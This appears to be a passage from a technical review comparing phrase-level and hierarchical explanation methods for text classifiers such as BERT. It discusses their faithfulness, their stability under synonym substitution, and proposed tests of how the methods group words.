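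The rankings also differ between columns. LIME was by far the worst method for BERT in one paper and the best word-level method in another. Chen and colleagues concluded that LIME cannot fully interpret BERT, but Ju and colleagues' result, from 2,000 samples per review, suggests that LIME's low score reflects how Chen and colleagues ran it. HE with leave-one-out beat HEDGE on SST and fell slightly behind it on Rotten Tomatoes. Because the classifiers and implementations differ, the numbers can only be compared within a column.

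PE has by far the highest score in its column, but this score doesn't come from its tree either. Chen, Li and colleagues rank single words by their leave-one-out difference minus their weighted distances to the centre of the predicted class in the semantic probe's space and to the origin in the syntax probe's space. They again chose the weights by search.

When they removed one component at a time, dropping the leave-one-out difference hurt the results most. They did not remove both distances together, which would have left plain leave-one-out, so it is unclear how much the probes contribute. On Yelp, PE again had the highest AOPC, 0.138 against 0.075 for HE with LIME. PE's speed advantage is in building the trees, but this is useful only if the groups in those trees are right.

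### Measuring faithfulness level by level

In his 2025 thesis on integrated directional gradients (IDG), Ballestero Ribó adapted two word-level measures, comprehensiveness and sufficiency, to phrases. Comprehensiveness is the drop in probability when padding replaces every word that scores above a threshold t, and sufficiency is the drop when only those words remain. For "not very good", if only "not" passes the threshold, comprehensiveness is 0.73 − 0.05 = 0.68 and sufficiency is 0.73 − 0.62 = 0.11. A faithful explanation should have high comprehensiveness and low sufficiency.

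To avoid choosing one threshold, he scales the scores so that their absolute values sum to 1 and varies t from 0 to 1. The first measure is the area under the comprehensiveness curve, and the second is 1 minus the area under the sufficiency curve, so higher is better for both. For phrases, he stretches the parse trees until all branches are equally deep, computes the curves for each level and averages them. His results cover the HateXplain test posts that BERT classified correctly.

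| Scores | Comprehensiveness area | Sufficiency measure |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP, words | 0.13 | 0.73 |
| Integrated gradients, words | 0.10 | 0.70 |
| IDG, words | 0.08 | 0.68 |
| IDG, phrases | 0.13 | 0.72 |

Ballestero Ribó concludes that the phrase scores describe the model better than IDG's word scores, and about as well as SHAP's word scores. Some of that gain probably comes from the size of the groups. If 20 words each have a score of 0.05, no word passes a threshold above 0.05, so the comprehensiveness area cannot exceed 0.05. At the top of the tree, a single node has a score of 1, and padding replaces the whole text at every threshold. For any explanation method, the area is then the full difference between the model's output on the text and on the empty input.

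He recognises that long spans inflate the scores and gives less weight to levels where the spans cover more of the sentence. This reduces the influence of the upper levels but leaves the inflation within each level. Applying the measure to random phrase scores on the same trees would show how much inflation remains. The thesis doesn't compare the method with any other phrase method. A parser supplied all the trees, so the test evaluates the scores on the nodes, not the choice of nodes.

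### Stability

An explanation that changes completely after a trivial edit is hard to trust. *Can We Really Trust Explanations?* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) tested five word-scoring methods on 500 correctly classified reviews each from SST and IMDB. The tests replaced words with near-synonyms, kept the predicted class the same, and looked for the replacements that changed the explanation most. The table gives the results for BERT on SST after a single replacement. The correlation is between the word rankings before and after the change. The last column shows how many of the top five words stayed in the top five.

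| Method | Rank correlation | Top words retained |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.80 | 3.87 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.71 | 3.45 |
| Leave-one-out | 0.64 | 3.14 |
| SmoothGrad (gradients averaged over added noise) | 0.55 | 2.92 |
| Gradient | 0.48 | 2.83 |

The methods ranked in the same order for an LSTM and on IMDB, where the correlations were higher. Integrated gradients, a gradient method, came ahead of leave-one-out, although Yang and colleagues summarise the results as an advantage of methods that perturb the text over gradient methods. These correlations are also near-worst cases, and leave-one-out's rose from 0.64 to 0.76 when they replaced words in random order.

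Some of the instability in the explanations may faithfully reflect the model. In one example, "fine acting" became "terrific acting". Both phrases are positive, but a classifier may reasonably give "terrific" more weight, and a faithful explanation should then change too. Yang and colleagues required only that the predicted class stay the same, so the logits could still shift considerably.

They didn't test trees, which could be less stable than word scores because small differences decide which groups form. For the negative class, HEDGE cuts "not very good" before "good", where the interaction is 2.6, rather than before "very", where it is 3.5. If a synonym for "very" lowered the score of the phrase "very good" alone from 3.0 to 2.0 and left every other score unchanged, the interaction before "very" would fall to 2.5. HEDGE would then cut there and build the other tree. The word scores in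 the bottom row would stay the same, so a stability test of those scores would find no change.

The only stability results for ACD's trees come from adversarial attacks on images of handwritten digits. Singh and colleagues concluded from them that ACD's hierarchy captures fundamental features of an image and largely ignores spurious noise. However, the attacks changed the classifier's prediction. A faithful explanation should show how the noise did this, and a tree that barely changes may not capture this effect. A fairer test for text would replace words with synonyms while keeping the prediction fixed, preferably with a limit on how far the logits may move.

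### Testing the grouping itself

A test of the grouping has to give different results for different trees of the same text. One possible test is to use the tree to predict the classifier's output on sets of words that the tree doesn't display. A simple rule adds up the scores of the words present and the interactions of every group whose words are all present. With the tree [not [very good]], the rule predicts 1.5 for "not good", the sum of the two word scores, because no displayed group contains just those two words. The table shows the rule's predictions for all three trees of "not very good", along with predictions made by adding up Shapley values.

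| Explanation | not good | not very | very good | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier's actual score | −1.5 | −0.4 | 3.0 | |
| [not [very good]] | 1.5 | −0.4 | 3.0 | 1.0 |
| [[not very] good] | 1.5 | −0.4 | 2.1 | 1.3 |
| [[not … good] very] | −1.5 | −0.4 | 2.1 | 0.3 |
| Shapley values | −1.38 | −1.78 | 1.17 | 1.1 |

The three trees have the same bottom row and the same score for the whole sentence, but their errors differ by a factor of four. Joining "not" and "good" explains this classifier best because it captures the strongest interaction early. The tree [[not very] good] does slightly worse than the Shapley values, which show no groups.

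Longer texts need a less strict rule. If a review's top node spans all 20 words, the strict rule drops that node's interaction as soon as "the" is missing, although "the" probably had nothing to do with it. The tree doesn't determine which words an interaction needs, so anyone running this test has to choose a rule in advance and apply it to every method. The word sets should also keep a good share of the review, since the classifier's output on two or three words out of 20 may be a poor guide to how it classifies whole reviews.

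Another approach is to compare different trees for one classifier while keeping the word scores the same. Ju and colleagues come closest to this by comparing free, adjacent and random merging. All three versions used leave-one-out scores and the same BERT model, so the differences in AOPC came from the groups. On MNLI, merging by interaction improved on word scores, while random merging brought almost no gain. This is the best evidence here that the choice of groups matters for faithfulness, but it compares only versions of HE. The same experiment could include groupings from ACD, HEDGE and a parser, with all phrases scored the same way.

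Recent work has extended deletion from words to larger units without comparing trees. *From Scoring to Explanations* (2026) tests models that rate teaching quality from classroom transcripts. The experiments delete whole sentences in ranked order and record how much the rating changes after each deletion. The sentences are fixed in advance and do not nest, so the test evaluates their ranking.

*CafGa* (2025) lets users group words as they like and measures fidelity by deleting or inserting the groups. Its developers acknowledge that it is questionable whether these measures apply to groups. They also note that using fewer groups takes less computation but can hide important information inside a group, while using many groups improves fidelity but takes much longer. Comparing trees at the same number of groups and deleted words would keep this trade-off from deciding the result.
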